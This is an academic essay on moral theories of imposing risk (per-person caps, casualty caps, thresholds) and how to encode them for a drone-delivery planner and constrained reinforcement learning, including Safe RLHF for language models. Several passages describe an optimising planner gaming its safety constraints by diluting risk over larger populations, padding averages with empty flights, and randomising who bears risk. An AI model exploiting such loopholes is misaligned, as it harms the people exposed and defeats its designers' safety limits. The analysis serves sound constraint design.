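A defender of the ex ante view could accept the risky antidote but object to leaving a particular man to die to cure other people's headaches, because only the antidote is in the interest of each person affected beforehand. Dougherty tests this defence with a roulette wheel that distributes antidotes at random to a billion poisoned people. We can load it with a billion vials that only save lives, or with one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures headaches. The second batch is in everyone's interest beforehand, because each person's chance of missing out is one in a billion, but one person is certain to die. Dougherty thinks choosing the second batch is clearly wrong. A per-person cap treats the wheel the same as a billion separate patients who each take the risky antidote, because each person's risk is the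 same. An any-harm bound can distinguish the two cases, since the chance of at least one death is 100% with the wheel and about 63% with the separate patients, but any limit strict enough to be useful would forbid both.

Dougherty admits that he has found no solution, and does not say which conviction to give up. Giving up the first would mean weighing total benefits against total deaths, which fits a cap on expected casualties. Giving up the second would rule out lifts to the airport, sushi and kisses. For someone writing a rule, his puzzle is the dilution of plan A, restated as a conflict between two moral convictions. His examples are milder than the drone case, though, because he leaves out risks to bystanders, whom a drone rule mostly protects.

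### Combining the two views

Lazar wants to keep the judgement that one life matters more than any number of headaches and still allow everyday risks. He describes this as a step towards a decision theory for deontologists, which he thinks advances in artificial intelligence have made more urgent. A satisfactory principle, in his view, has to meet four requirements:

- If the harms are of comparable seriousness, many small risks can outweigh one large risk.
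- No number of people at risk of a trivial harm can outweigh one person's high risk of death.
- Enough of them can outweigh one person's very low risk of death.
- It can be permissible to begin a long series of acts that bring trivial benefits at a very low risk each, even though somebody will very probably die in the end.

Maximising expected value fails the second requirement. In Lazar's example, Xavier has a 99% chance of dying without treatment, and there is a 10% chance that a billion other people have a headache. The headaches matter only if Xavier is not dying, and the chance that he is fine and the others are ill is one in a thousand. If saving his life is worth a million and curing each headache is worth one, treating Xavier has an expected value of 990,000 (the paper gives 999,000) and treating the headaches has an expected value of a million. Maximising expected value therefore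 means treating the headaches, even though Xavier is almost certainly dying.

A purely ex ante principle fails the first requirement, because it requires saving Xavier from a 50% risk of death rather than saving any number of people from a one-in-ten-million risk each. A purely ex post principle fails the fourth. It allows a single choice that cures headaches at a one-in-100,000 risk to someone's life, since nobody has to suffer a headache to avert such a small risk. But 100,000 such choices, approved together, carry one expected death. The principle forbids the series, because each sufferer would have to put up with her headache to prevent a death.

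Lazar looks for a better principle in our duties to rescue people. Suppose a rescuer could stop a bomb in either a subway station or an airport lounge, and each bomb would kill 100 people on average. More people pass through the subway, so each of them runs a lower risk, but the rescuer seems to have a duty to accept the same danger in both cases. Yet she would have no duty to accept a 90% risk of death to prevent headaches, however many there were. Lazar concludes that we should compare one person's *risk*, as assessed beforehand, with the expected *harms* to the people on the other side. In his first version of the principle, a person has a claim to protection from her risk unless those harms sufficiently outweigh it, and only harms serious enough to compete with hers count. We should then satisfy the greatest total of claims.

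For the drones, this supports a per-person cap when the benefits are trivial and a comparison of expected casualties when lives are at stake on both sides. If 1% counts as a high risk, no number of parcels could justify plan B, though the second requirement doesn't specify a threshold. Enough parcels could justify plan A. Some of Lazar's allies would add an any-harm bound, under which trivial benefits stop counting once it is likely enough that *somebody* will die. Lazar does not require this because it conflicts with the fourth requirement.

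Francis arrives at a similar mixture from partial aggregation, the view that enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. He thinks philosophers have confused three things that the "strength" of a claim can mean: how much it adds to the total, its power to exclude weaker claims from the total, and its ability to stay in the total when it competes with a stronger claim. He proposes that the first two depend on the person's expected loss and the third on the worst that could happen to the person. A small risk of death can therefore compete with a certain death but cannot exclude a broken finger. In the four choices above, he would save the 800, remove the small risk to the eight million, spare Ted, and prevent the broken fingers instead of stopping the lottery. When only deaths are at stake, he compares expected casualties, so he considers plans A and C equally bad.

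Joe Horton objects to theories that would let one Californian, chosen at random, die to spare everyone in a sufficiently populous Texas a migraine. Francis's view has this result, and Francis accepts it, offering a comparison with in-flight entertainment. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If the industry that makes the screens pollutes in proportion to its size, it causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, and it is far from obvious that we should shut it down. The case for closing it would seem much stronger if it leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy every year. This contrast shows that people react differently to known victims, but it is weaker evidence that the difference matters morally, since people may find it easier to ignore victims they cannot name.

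### A threshold without a choice of number

Some deontologists start from the prohibition itself rather than from the claims of the people it protects. They have to say how probable a violation must be before an act is forbidden, and any number they choose can look arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives one from the modest principle that a rational agent does not choose a stochastically dominated option, since there seems to be no good reason to do so. One option **stochastically dominates** another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both have an even chance of paying at least $1 but only the first can pay $2.

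In Tarsney's example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. The promise aside, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad, so no amount of fun can compensate. Let *q* be the probability that he promised. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, and has probability *q* of being worth at least 20. The game is worth at least 20 only if he did not promise, so that probability is 1 − *q*. Painting therefore dominates the game when *q* ≥ 1 − *q*, or *q* ≥ 0.5. If his team has only a two-in-three chance of winning and he would hate to see it lose, the condition becomes *q* ≥ ⅔(1 − *q*), which lowers the threshold to 0.4.

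This is a chance constraint whose δ follows from the argument. A threshold of 0.5 for a whole year of flying rules out plan A, which has a 63% chance of a casualty, but permits the half-size fleet, which has a 39% chance. (Tarsney applies the threshold to each choice separately, so a planner that decided flight by flight would never reach it.) Hardly anyone would accept a 39% chance of killing someone to deliver parcels. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not be content with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and presents 0.5 as the least caution that a deontologist must show, so a stricter threshold needs a further argument.

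Tarsney points out that the argument works just as well with finite values, such as 9,001 for keeping a promise and −9,001 for breaking one. But compliance must count as a positive good, worth at least as much as the benefit given up. If keeping the drones on the ground is merely neutral, it dominates flying only if flying is certain to kill, because otherwise flying has some chance of turning out better. Tarsney reports that the argument requires fewer assumptions if the agent is also uncertain about the background value of all its options. It is then enough that violations are bad or that compliance is good, and the threshold can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

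Tarsney sets out a series of cases in which any absolutist must reject some step. It begins with a 1% risk of killing one innocent person in order to save ten. Repeating this a thousand times, with different people, makes at least one death 99.996% likely. Next, the risks become linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, and finally the agent learns their names. If every step is acceptable, we may kill ten named people to save ten thousand. The expected number of deaths is ten in every case from the repetition onwards, so a cap on expected casualties treats those cases alike. The highest risk to any one person stays at 1% until the agent learns the names, when it rises to 100% for ten people. An absolutist who uses a per-person cap therefore rejects the last step. Tarsney finds that implausible, since it lets an agent kill people as long as it avoids finding out who they are. He would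 reject an earlier step, where a thousand separate choices become a single choice.

### What a fixed limit cannot do

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach examines theories that forbid any act whose riskiness exceeds a fixed value, whatever the alternatives are. Riskiness can be a probability, an average, a variance or another statistic, so his results cover the per-person cap, the casualty cap and the any-harm bound.

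One of his proofs uses the following conditions:

- Every act is either permissible or impermissible, and never both.
- Some acts are impermissible even though they are not certain to violate the constraint.
- Some acts are permissible even though they might violate it.
- If an agent has only two options, which do equal good, and one is less wrongful, then that one alone is permissible.

No fixed limit satisfies all four conditions. If two acts both exceed the limit and do equal good, but one is less wrongful, the limit forbids both while the last condition permits the less wrongful one. That act is then both permissible and impermissible. The same problem arises for the drone planner when a drone loses a motor and every landing site in reach exceeds the cap. The cap forbids landing in a quiet car park just as it forbids landing in a school playground. A designer can require the planner to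 choose the least risky option when none complies, but the rule then depends on the alternatives and is no longer a fixed limit in Lee-Stronach's sense. A separate impossibility proof concerns small permissible risks that together exceed the limit.

Maximising expected moral value does not guarantee that an agent respects the constraint. Lee-Stronach proves that if each benefit adds the same value whatever else the act involves, enough benefits will outweigh any finite penalty for wrongdoing. He identifies two kinds of rule that satisfy his conditions. The first ranks respect for the constraint strictly above doing good, and uses benefits only to break ties. It permits a risky act only when the agent has no safer option. He acknowledges that under this rule even the slightest chance of doing right outweighs the certainty of doing any amount of good. For example, if the drones are safest on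 the ground, the rule keeps them there even when they could carry blood.

The second kind of rule lets benefits add up towards a ceiling below the value of respecting the constraint. Critics ask why one person's benefit should be worth less because other people benefit too. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good depends partly on not wronging anyone in the process, an idea he traces to Kant and to the contemporary philosopher Frances Kamm. This answer is persuasive for his main example, in which a society secures its happiness by torturing a child, but it is less clear why parcels should lose value when the fleet delivering them will probably harm nobody.

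A rule with such a ceiling can also lead to different formal bounds, depending on how it counts deaths. Suppose that a year's parcels are worth 0.45, that killing counts as a loss of 1, and that no number of parcels is worth as much as 1. If the loss is 1 however many people die, the planner may fly as long as *P*(*N* ≥ 1) is below 0.45, which permits the half-size fleet, at 0.39. If the loss is 1 for each victim, *E*[*N*] must be below 0.45, and the same fleet fails with 0.5. Lee-Stronach's proof works for either way of counting.

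## Caps on each person's risk, and dilution over larger populations

The per-person cap requires *p*ᵢ ≤ ε for everyone the rule covers, and the moral case for it is strongest where the people at risk also share the benefit. To use it, the designer has to turn it into constraints for a **solver**, the program that searches for the policy with the highest reward. She can write one constraint for each person,

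*p*₁ ≤ ε, *p*₂ ≤ ε, …, *p*ₙ ≤ ε,

or a single constraint on whoever is most exposed,

max *p*ᵢ ≤ ε.

Capping each person's risk at ε permits the same policies as capping the largest risk at ε, but a solver handles the two constraints differently. In a constrained Markov decision process, each *p*ᵢ is the expected total of its own cost function, which equals 1 at the step where a drone first injures person *i* and 0 at every other step. A city of a million people needs a million of these functions, but each is of the standard kind. No single cost function has the largest risk as its expected total, because who is most exposed depends on the policy. If the solver moves flights away from the night watchman's hut, the risk may become highest for a flower seller two streets away.

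The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Philosophy for Maintaining Occupational and Public Radiation Exposures* (2016) describes a regulation on the radioactive material, excluding radon, that certain licensed sites release into the air. The limit is written for the member of the public likely to receive the highest dose, who must not be expected to get more than 10 millirem a year from these releases. A licensee that learns of a higher dose has 30 days to report it. An inspector can work out which house gets the highest dose because the chimney doesn't move. A drone planner, however, chooses where the risk goes, so if the constraint covered only one named resident, the planner would route the flights over her neighbours. The solver therefore has to find the highest individual risk again for every policy it considers.

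Many solvers handle limits like these by putting a price on them. They maximise

reward − λ₁(*p*₁ − ε) − … − λₙ(*p*ₙ − ε),

where λᵢ, which is never negative, is the price of person *i*'s risk. The solver raises λᵢ while *p*ᵢ is over the cap and lowers it while *p*ᵢ is under. At the best policy, the price is zero for everyone whose risk is strictly below ε, so the planner gains nothing by making those people safer.

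In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car that keeps to the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip, and one that drives at 80% of the limit has half that chance. They value a quick, safe trip at 1, a slower safe trip at 0.9 and a fatal crash at −1,000,000. The faster car then has an expected value of about 0 and the slower one about 0.4, so a planner that maximises expected value slows down. A planner rewarded for quick arrivals under a cap of one in a million per trip drives at the speed limit, which most people also prefer. The cap in effect treats every risk below ε as zero, as people do with everyday driving.

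### What the cap secures

A cap of one in a million protects the watchman in plan B, and no amount of reward can buy an exception.

A planner that may randomise can get around the cap on each person's risk, and the best policy for a constrained problem is often a random mixture of simpler ones. Suppose 10,000 watchmen work in huts around the city. At the start of the year, the planner picks one at random and sends the risky flights over his hut. Before the draw, each watchman's risk is 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which meets the cap. After the draw, the chosen watchman's risk is 1%. The cap protects him only if the planner must meet it again once the result is known.

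The per-person cap also stops far-fetched threats from grounding the fleet. Suppose an anonymous message claims that the drones' radio signals will set off events that kill all eight billion people on Earth, and the planner gives this a probability of one in a billion. The expected number of deaths is 8, which is 800 times the casualty cap of 0.01, but each person's risk is one in a billion, a thousandth of the per-person cap. Adding trillions of future people to the story would raise the expected deaths without changing anyone's individual risk. Philosophers call this sort of threat Pascal's mugging. A casualty cap lets anyone stop every flight by naming a large enough number of victims, whereas a per-person cap requires the story to be at least somewhat believable.

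This protection covers only threats with a total probability below ε. A thousand such stories, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, would add up to one in a million and use up each person's whole allowance. The cap also permits well-founded dangers of the same size, which is why it allows plan C, where one rare fault kills the entire city.

### Dilution

Suppose an agent exposes *n* people, and each of them bears exactly the risk that the cap allows. Expected casualties are the sum of the individual risks, so

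*E*[*N*] = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = ε + ε + … + ε = *n*ε.

The rule caps each person's risk at ε but doesn't limit *n*, the number of people the agent serves. If the agent earns *b* units of reward per person, its total reward is *nb*. Doubling *n* doubles both the reward and the expected casualties, and every individual constraint still holds. A planner already operating at the cap in one city therefore earns more by expanding to a second, and the cap never gives it a reason to stop expanding.

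Francis gives an extreme example of this, though he uses it against the ex ante view and not against caps. A lottery will pick a trillion people to die out of a quintillion (a million trillion) inhabitants of Andromeda. Each inhabitant's risk is one in a million. If a drone company ran the lottery, it would comply with the per-person cap.

Software can reach very large populations. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its chatbot ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Suppose a rule allowed ChatGPT to put each user at a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm per week, a figure invented for this example. At the cap, the expected number of people harmed would be 1,200,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 1,200 a week. ПРАЙМ also reports that ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly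 users in February, so the expected number harmed each week would have risen from about 900 to 1,200 in seven months, even though each user's risk stayed the same.

Dilution can also happen when the agent isn't trying to grow. If a fixed amount of risky work puts some people over the cap, the agent can comply by spreading the work over more people. For example, a planner's flights might cause 0.5 expected casualties a year, all in a district of 400,000 people. Each resident's risk is then 1.25 in a million, which is over the cap. The planner could cut flights, or it could use longer routes that also cross the suburbs. If the longer routes raise the total to 0.55, the fleet complies once 550,000 people share the risk equally, even though the cap has led to more expected casualties.

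Radiation safety officers have known about this problem for decades. The NRC's *Information Relevant to Ensuring That Occupational Radiation Exposures at Nuclear Power Stations*, a guide whose current text dates from 1978, warns that controlling the highest individual dose "is not sufficient". It advises against holding workers to a fraction of the permitted dose if this would expose more people and raise the total dose. The guide assumes that harm is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold, so the expected number of people harmed is proportional to the total dose.

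Capping each worker's radiation dose can raise the total dose. In an invented example, a repair takes four hours in a spot where a worker receives 0.5 rem an hour, and walking in and out adds 0.1 rem per person. One worker doing the whole job receives 2.1 rem. If the station limits each worker to 0.5 rem, the job needs five people, who work 48 minutes each and together receive 2.5 rem. The limit cuts the highest dose by about three quarters but raises the total by almost a fifth.

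The guide addresses this by asking stations to keep both each worker's annual dose and the sum of all workers' doses as low as is reasonably achievable. The NRC put no number on the sum because it lacked the data on operating experience and costs to derive one. Annual totals at the stations had ranged from less than 100 to more than 5,000 man-rems, the unit for doses added up over workers. The NRC's *Occupational Health (Division 8)*, a list of guides last updated in September 2024, still gives the 1978 text as the latest revision, although a 2018 review noted issues for future consideration. People can work with "as low as is reasonably achievable" because they can argue about what is reasonable, but a solver needs a numerical limit on total harm, or at least a penalty for each unit of it.

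### The highest risk and the average risk

A limit on "the risk per person" could mean a limit on the highest individual risk, as in the per-person cap, or on the average risk, *E*[*N*] ÷ *n* ≤ ε. The average version is equivalent to *E*[*N*] ≤ *n*ε, so it caps expected casualties, with an allowance that grows with the number of people counted. It doesn't stop the planner from concentrating all the allowed risk on one person.

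| Who is counted, and what risk they bear | Highest *p*ᵢ | Average *p*ᵢ | *E*[*N*] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watchman at 0.01 and 99 people at zero | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
| The watchman at 0.01 and 9,999 people at zero | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| A million people at 10⁻⁶ each | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Ten million people at 10⁻⁶ each | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |

With an average limit of one in a million, the watchman's 1% risk breaks the rule when the operator counts 100 people and satisfies it when the operator counts 10,000. The flights are the same in both cases, and no drone ever flies over the 9,900 added people. In a city of a million, the same limit would let the planner kill the watchman for certain, since one certain death divided by a million people is exactly one in a million. Adding unexposed people never makes a cap on the highest individual risk easier to meet.

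A designer can introduce an average without noticing when she simplifies a rule. To avoid writing a separate constraint for each of a city's million residents, she might divide the city into blocks of 100 residents and cap each block's average risk at one in a million. One resident of a block could then bear a risk of one in 10,000 if the other 99 bore none. To keep every resident's risk below one in a million, she would have to cap the risk to the most exposed resident of each block.

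The choice of boundary also matters for nuclear plants. In 1998 the NRC noted that its safety goal for society used the average individual's risk within 10 miles of a plant, while its other analyses added up the risk to everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large. If risk falls with distance, moving the boundary outwards lowers the average, because the people added are at less risk, but it can only raise the total. The narrower circle is therefore more cautious for an average, and the wider one for a total. With either circle, the average doesn't reflect how many people are exposed, so a plant beside a large town passes as easily as one beside a village if the average risk is the same.

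Companies usually report safety as a rate per user, per trip or per mile, and these rates are averages too. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports figures OpenAI released in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI described conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare". These figures count users in distress, whatever the cause, so they don't measure harm done by the chatbot, but they show that a low rate can still cover many people. If the number of users grows from 800 million to 1.2 billion while the 0.15% rate falls by a third, to 0.10%,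 the number of people is still 1.2 million.

An optimising agent can lower a rate of harm by adding to the denominator. Suppose the drone rule limits the average risk per flight to one in a million, and the planner wants to make 1,000 flights over a street market at a risk of one in 10,000 each. The expected harm is 0.1 casualties, and the average risk is 100 times the limit. The planner can meet the limit by also sending 99,000 empty drones back and forth over a reservoir. If those flights put nobody at risk, the average over all 100,000 flights is exactly one in a million, but the people in the market are no safer. Under a limit per mile, the planner could do the same with long loops over open water.

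Beckers and colleagues propose a way to sum harm across people while protecting those who bear an unfair share. Their model adds up everyone's expected harm, then adds a penalty α if the average in some group exceeds the population average by at least β. The designer has to name the groups in advance, and could include every set of up to five people. If each person is listed as a group of one, the larger groups add nothing, because a group's average cannot exceed the expected harm to its most exposed member. The penalty then applies when the highest expected harm to any one person exceeds the population average by at least β.

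A planner can narrow that gap by lowering the highest risk or by raising everyone else's. Suppose β is 0.005, and the watchman bears a risk of 0.01 while 999 other people bear none. This plan incurs the penalty. If the planner raises everyone else's risk to 0.006, the gap shrinks to about 0.004 and the penalty disappears, but the expected number of casualties rises from 0.01 to about 6. For any α above 6, the model ranks the second plan higher, and Beckers and colleagues suggest that α could be large. A cap on the highest risk doesn't create this incentive, because it compares each person's risk with a fixed number rather than with other people's risks.

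### Repairs and what they cost

Fixing the population in advance can limit dilution. If the rule lists the city's million residents and forbids exposing anyone else, *E*[*N*] can never exceed 1 casualty a year, and the operator cannot lower an average by adding people from other cities. But that limit is still far above the casualty cap, and a fleet that starts by exposing 10,000 of the listed residents can grow to reach it without breaking the rule. A cap on the average risk over the list would also still allow the watchman to bear all the risk.

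A list also goes out of date. Babies, tourists and new arrivals are not on it, so the designer must either ground drones wherever an unlisted person may be standing or leave those people unprotected. A list of a chatbot's 900 million users made in February 2026 would have been about 300 million names short by September, even if nobody had stopped using the chatbot. Someone has to approve each extension of the list, and this is perhaps its main benefit, since it leaves decisions about growth to people instead of the planner.

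Another repair is to require that each person gain at least as much as she risks. If *h* is the harm of an injury and *b*ᵢ is the benefit to person *i*, the planner must satisfy *p*ᵢ*h* ≤ *b*ᵢ for everyone as well as the cap. Under this rule, a planner could not expand over a new suburb whose residents get nothing from the drones. Taken literally, the rule also forbids flying over a man who never orders a parcel, though he may benefit indirectly. If delivery vans put each pedestrian at a risk of two in a million a year (an invented figure), and drones that replace them all bring this down to 0.5 in a million, the fleet makes him safer. To count this benefit, the operator would have to estimate how many vans the drones replace, and it profits from a high estimate.

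This repair does not limit the total expected harm. In the vaccination example, vaccinating a billion children instead of 100 million would raise the expected deaths from 100 to 1,000 without changing each child's prospects. Some philosophers suggest that people who stand to gain from such a package of risks and benefits would withdraw their objections to its risks. Francis finds the appeal to each child's prospects persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine will turn out to have been against the interests of the children who die, and one might hold that this matters more.

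If the benefit test replaces the cap instead of adding to it, the people who depend most on the fleet lose the most protection. A housebound customer who gets all her food by drone might gain enough to justify a risk of one in 10,000, while her neighbour, who orders a book now and then, could be exposed to only a hundredth of that risk. The planner could then send its riskiest flights over the housebound customer's home.

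The most direct repair is to shrink the cap as the population grows. A **population-scaled cap** sets ε = *c*/*n*, which gives

*E*[*N*] ≤ *n* × *c*/*n* = *c*.

With *c* = 0.01, the cap per person is 10⁻⁸ for a city of a million and 1.25 × 10⁻¹² for a world of eight billion. Dilution then cannot push the total above *c*, but the cap also forbids some plans whose totals are within *c*. Plan D meets the casualty cap, but each of the 10,000 residents it exposes bears a hundred times the risk allowed by a cap scaled to the whole city. Only a plan that spreads risk evenly over all million residents can use the full allowance, so a planner trying to fly as much as possible has a reason to expose every street to risk.

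Scaling the cap to the world's population is much more restrictive. If a single flight's one-in-a-million risk falls evenly on a million residents, each bears a risk of 10⁻¹². A second flight would raise that to 2 × 10⁻¹², above the limit, so the fleet could fly only once a year. Operators also couldn't confirm a risk that small by counting accidents.

The designer could let *n* be the number of people the plan actually exposes, which would permit plan D. But if the planner exposes only the watchman, *n* is 1 and his cap is 0.01, so plan B also complies. Scaling by the number exposed removes the protection that the per-person cap was there to give, and the planner can loosen the cap by narrowing its routes. To prevent this, the rule has to take whichever limit is lower:

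*p*ᵢ ≤ min(10⁻⁶, 0.01/*n*).

Up to 10,000 people, the fixed limit of one in a million applies. Beyond that, the scaled limit takes over.

Even then, one person's protection depends on how many others the fleet exposes. The cap allows a risk of one in a million to a resident of a small town where drones fly over 10,000 people, but only one in a hundred million to a resident of the big city, although an injury would be as bad for either of them. If the operator merges the two networks, the town resident's limit drops a hundredfold, even though nobody has reconsidered her situation. This fits poorly with the principle behind Francis's verdict that sharing the lottery with millions of others did not strengthen Bill's claim. That principle is about comparing claims, not about caps, but under a scaled cap, whether the same risk to the same woman is acceptable depends on how many strangers share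 it.

The principle still allows the planner to add claims together after assessing each one separately, as Francis himself does. A rule can follow the same order by setting ε according to what one person may be asked to bear, then limiting the total separately. Plan D then complies and plan B does not. The townswoman's own limit stays the same however far the fleet expands.

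## Caps on expected casualties

A cap on expected casualties limits the total directly by requiring *E*[*N*] ≤ *c*. For the drones, *c* is 0.01 a year. Safety limits for rocket launches cap the same quantity. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning still usually limit an expected total, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does.

A cap on expected casualties is convenient because expected values add up over steps as well as over people. The designer needs only one cost function, which counts the people newly injured at each step, instead of a separate one for each of a million people, as a per-person cap would require.

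### One price for every casualty

The prices that enforce per-person caps are called **Lagrange multipliers**, and the technique is the **Lagrangian method**. A casualty cap needs only one multiplier, λ, which applies to every casualty. The solver maximises

reward − λ(*E*[*N*] − *c*).

As long as λ stays fixed, λ*c* is a constant, so the planner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each injury costs λ units of reward. The solver repeats three steps:

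1. Find the policy that does best at the current price, or at least move towards it.
2. Estimate that policy's expected casualties, usually by averaging over simulated runs.
3. Add α(*E*[*N*] − *c*) to the price, where α is a step size, and reset the price to zero if it has become negative.

Suppose the planner has four plans to choose from, with invented figures for the parcels and casualties in a year:

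| Plan | Parcels delivered | *E*[*N*] |
|---|---|---|
| Direct routes | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| Short detours | 400,000 | 0.05 |
| Long detours | 300,000 | 0.01 |
| Grounded | 0 | 0 |

Let α be one million. The price starts at zero, so the planner chooses direct routes. Their expected casualties exceed the cap by 0.49, so the price rises to 490,000 parcels per casualty. At that price, direct routes are worth 500,000 − 245,000 = 255,000 parcels and short detours are worth 400,000 − 24,500 = 375,500, so the planner switches to short detours. These exceed the cap by 0.04, so each round adds 40,000 to the price. After 51 such rounds the price is 2.53 million, and long detours become the best plan. They meet the cap exactly, so the price stops changing.

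The cap and the available plans set the exchange rate at 2.53 million parcels per injury, without anyone deciding that an injury was worth that many. Any rate between 2.5 million and 30 million would have led to the same plan.

A single penalty per expected casualty is enough because raising it never makes the best plan more dangerous. Suppose plan *X* is best at one penalty and plan *Y* is best at a higher one. *X* scores at least as well as *Y* at the lower penalty, and *Y* scores at least as well as *X* at the higher penalty. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and shows that *Y* has no more expected casualties than *X*. The solver can therefore search for the right penalty by repeatedly halving the range. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models and describes the penalty multiplier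 as a shadow price for harmfulness. Its proof assumes that at least one policy has an expected harmfulness strictly below the limit.

The price does not always settle. If long detours had 0.005 expected casualties instead of 0.01, each round of long detours would lower the price by 5,000 and each round of short detours would raise it by 40,000. Near 2.2 million the planner would keep switching between them, with about eight rounds of long detours for each round of short ones. Expected casualties would average 0.01 over those rounds, but an operator who stopped training on a round of short detours would deploy a plan with five times the permitted expected casualties.

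In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise the Lagrangian method for guaranteeing compliance only on average over training. They instead apply a fixed penalty λ only to the excess over the cap, so the solver maximises reward − λ × max(*E*[*N*] − *c*, 0). If the best possible reward is 500,000 parcels and grounding the fleet earns nothing, the chosen plan cannot exceed the cap by more than 500,000/λ, because otherwise grounding would score higher. A penalty of 500 million parcels per casualty therefore limits the excess to 0.001 expected casualties.

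In the first example, the planner broke the cap for 52 rounds before it complied. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but not over a real city. To avoid them, Vignola and colleagues require the expected cost to stay under the limit in every round of learning. Their agent samples many plausible models of how its surroundings behave and accepts only policies that satisfy a tightened limit in all of them. The limit still applies to an expected total.

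### Loading the allowance on one person

The cap counts every expected casualty equally, so the planner gains nothing by spreading risk across people. It uses the allowance wherever it can deliver the most parcels per unit of risk. Suppose that for each one-in-a-million chance of an injury, flights over the night watchman's hut deliver 40 parcels and flights over anybody else deliver 30. With an allowance of 0.01, the planner can then deliver 400,000 parcels if the watchman bears all the risk and 300,000 if other people do. It chooses plan B, which gives him a 1% risk. Adding to his risk uses up the allowance at the same rate however much risk he already bears, so even a small advantage in parcels per unit of risk is enough to concentrate all of it on him.

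If *c* is 1 or more, the cap permits an action that is certain to kill someone. An operator that runs drones in a hundred cities, each with an allowance of 0.01 expected casualties a year, could ask to pool the allowances into a single cap of one. The planner could then use the whole allowance on a route that was sure to kill the watchman.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a familiar case of this kind. Billy, a healthy man, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ, and his organs would save all five. If everyone's current state of health is the default, killing Billy harms one person and leaving him alone harms nobody, so an agent that *minimises* harm spares him. An agent with a cap of one expected casualty does not spare him, because it may cause one death and is rewarded for the patients it saves.

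### Rare catastrophes and enormous tolls

Plan E has a one-in-100-million chance of killing all 1,000,000 people in the city. With a penalty of 2.53 million parcels per expected casualty, the penalty for Plan E is 2,530,000 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 25,300 parcels. Plan D, which exposes 10,000 people to small independent risks, has the same penalty, so a planner will switch from D to E if E delivers one more parcel. To prevent this, a designer needs another constraint, such as a tail measure, which limits the worst outcomes instead of the average.

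Setting the maximum cost of a single step too low can make this failure worse. Vignola and colleagues assume that this cost has an upper bound, as is common in the field. If one drone fault can kill everyone in the city, the bound must be at least a million people. Suppose a designer sets it at 100 because very large costs make training unstable. Plan E's expected cost then falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, and the planner could accept a plan with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone because its calculated expected cost would be only 0.01.

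Without such a bound, the cap can fail in the opposite way and forbid almost everything. An act breaks the cap if it has more than a *c*/*T* chance of killing *T* people. For a toll of eight billion and *c* = 0.01, that is a chance of about one in a trillion. The planner's probability that the anonymous message about deadly radio signals was true easily exceeded this. Even without a threat, a planner can exceed it if it is not completely certain that no flight will ever start a chain of events that ends in a war or an epidemic. If each tenfold increase in the imagined toll lowers the planner's probability by less than a factor of ten, the expected total is infinite, and the fleet has to stay on the ground.

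The fleet can fly again if the rule limits how many casualties any one event can count for. The planner gave the message a probability of one in a billion, so with a ceiling of a million people, the message adds only 0.001 expected casualties. But the planner then treats the death of everyone on Earth as no worse than the death of everyone in the city. Lowering the ceiling makes it harder for far-fetched stories to trigger the cap, but it also weakens the cap's protection against real catastrophes. The designer therefore has to judge how far to trust the planner's smallest probabilities.

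### When safe cases earn credit

The number of people harmed is never negative, so a year without accidents cannot cancel the casualties from a later accident. The designer makes this kind of **offsetting** possible if she counts some outcomes as negative casualties. Suppose the fleet starts carrying blood and she subtracts each life it saves from its casualties. If it saves ten people a year, it can kill ten others and the total will still be zero. The designer can avoid this by counting lives saved as reward and leaving them out of the casualty count.

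The best evidence on offsetting comes from language models, where the average runs over prompts instead of people. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to be helpful while limiting the harm in its answers. Crowdworkers labelled answers as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and compared answers in pairs to judge which was more harmful. The researchers used these judgements to train a cost model, a second network that scores harmful answers above zero and safe answers below zero. Because the cost model also learned from the comparisons, it scores a very safe answer lower than a barely safe one.

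The researchers first wrote down the constraint they wanted, which was a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they required only that the *average* cost plus a constant *d* be at most zero. They then applied the Lagrangian method, with a moving average of recent costs as the estimate, and updated the price by the rule

new λ = λ × exp(αλ × (average cost + *d*)).

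Each update multiplies the penalty weight by an exponential, which keeps the weight positive. The weight rises when average harm is above the cap and falls when the average is low enough, so that training can then concentrate on helpfulness.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The team also tried seven fixed weights on harm, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight.

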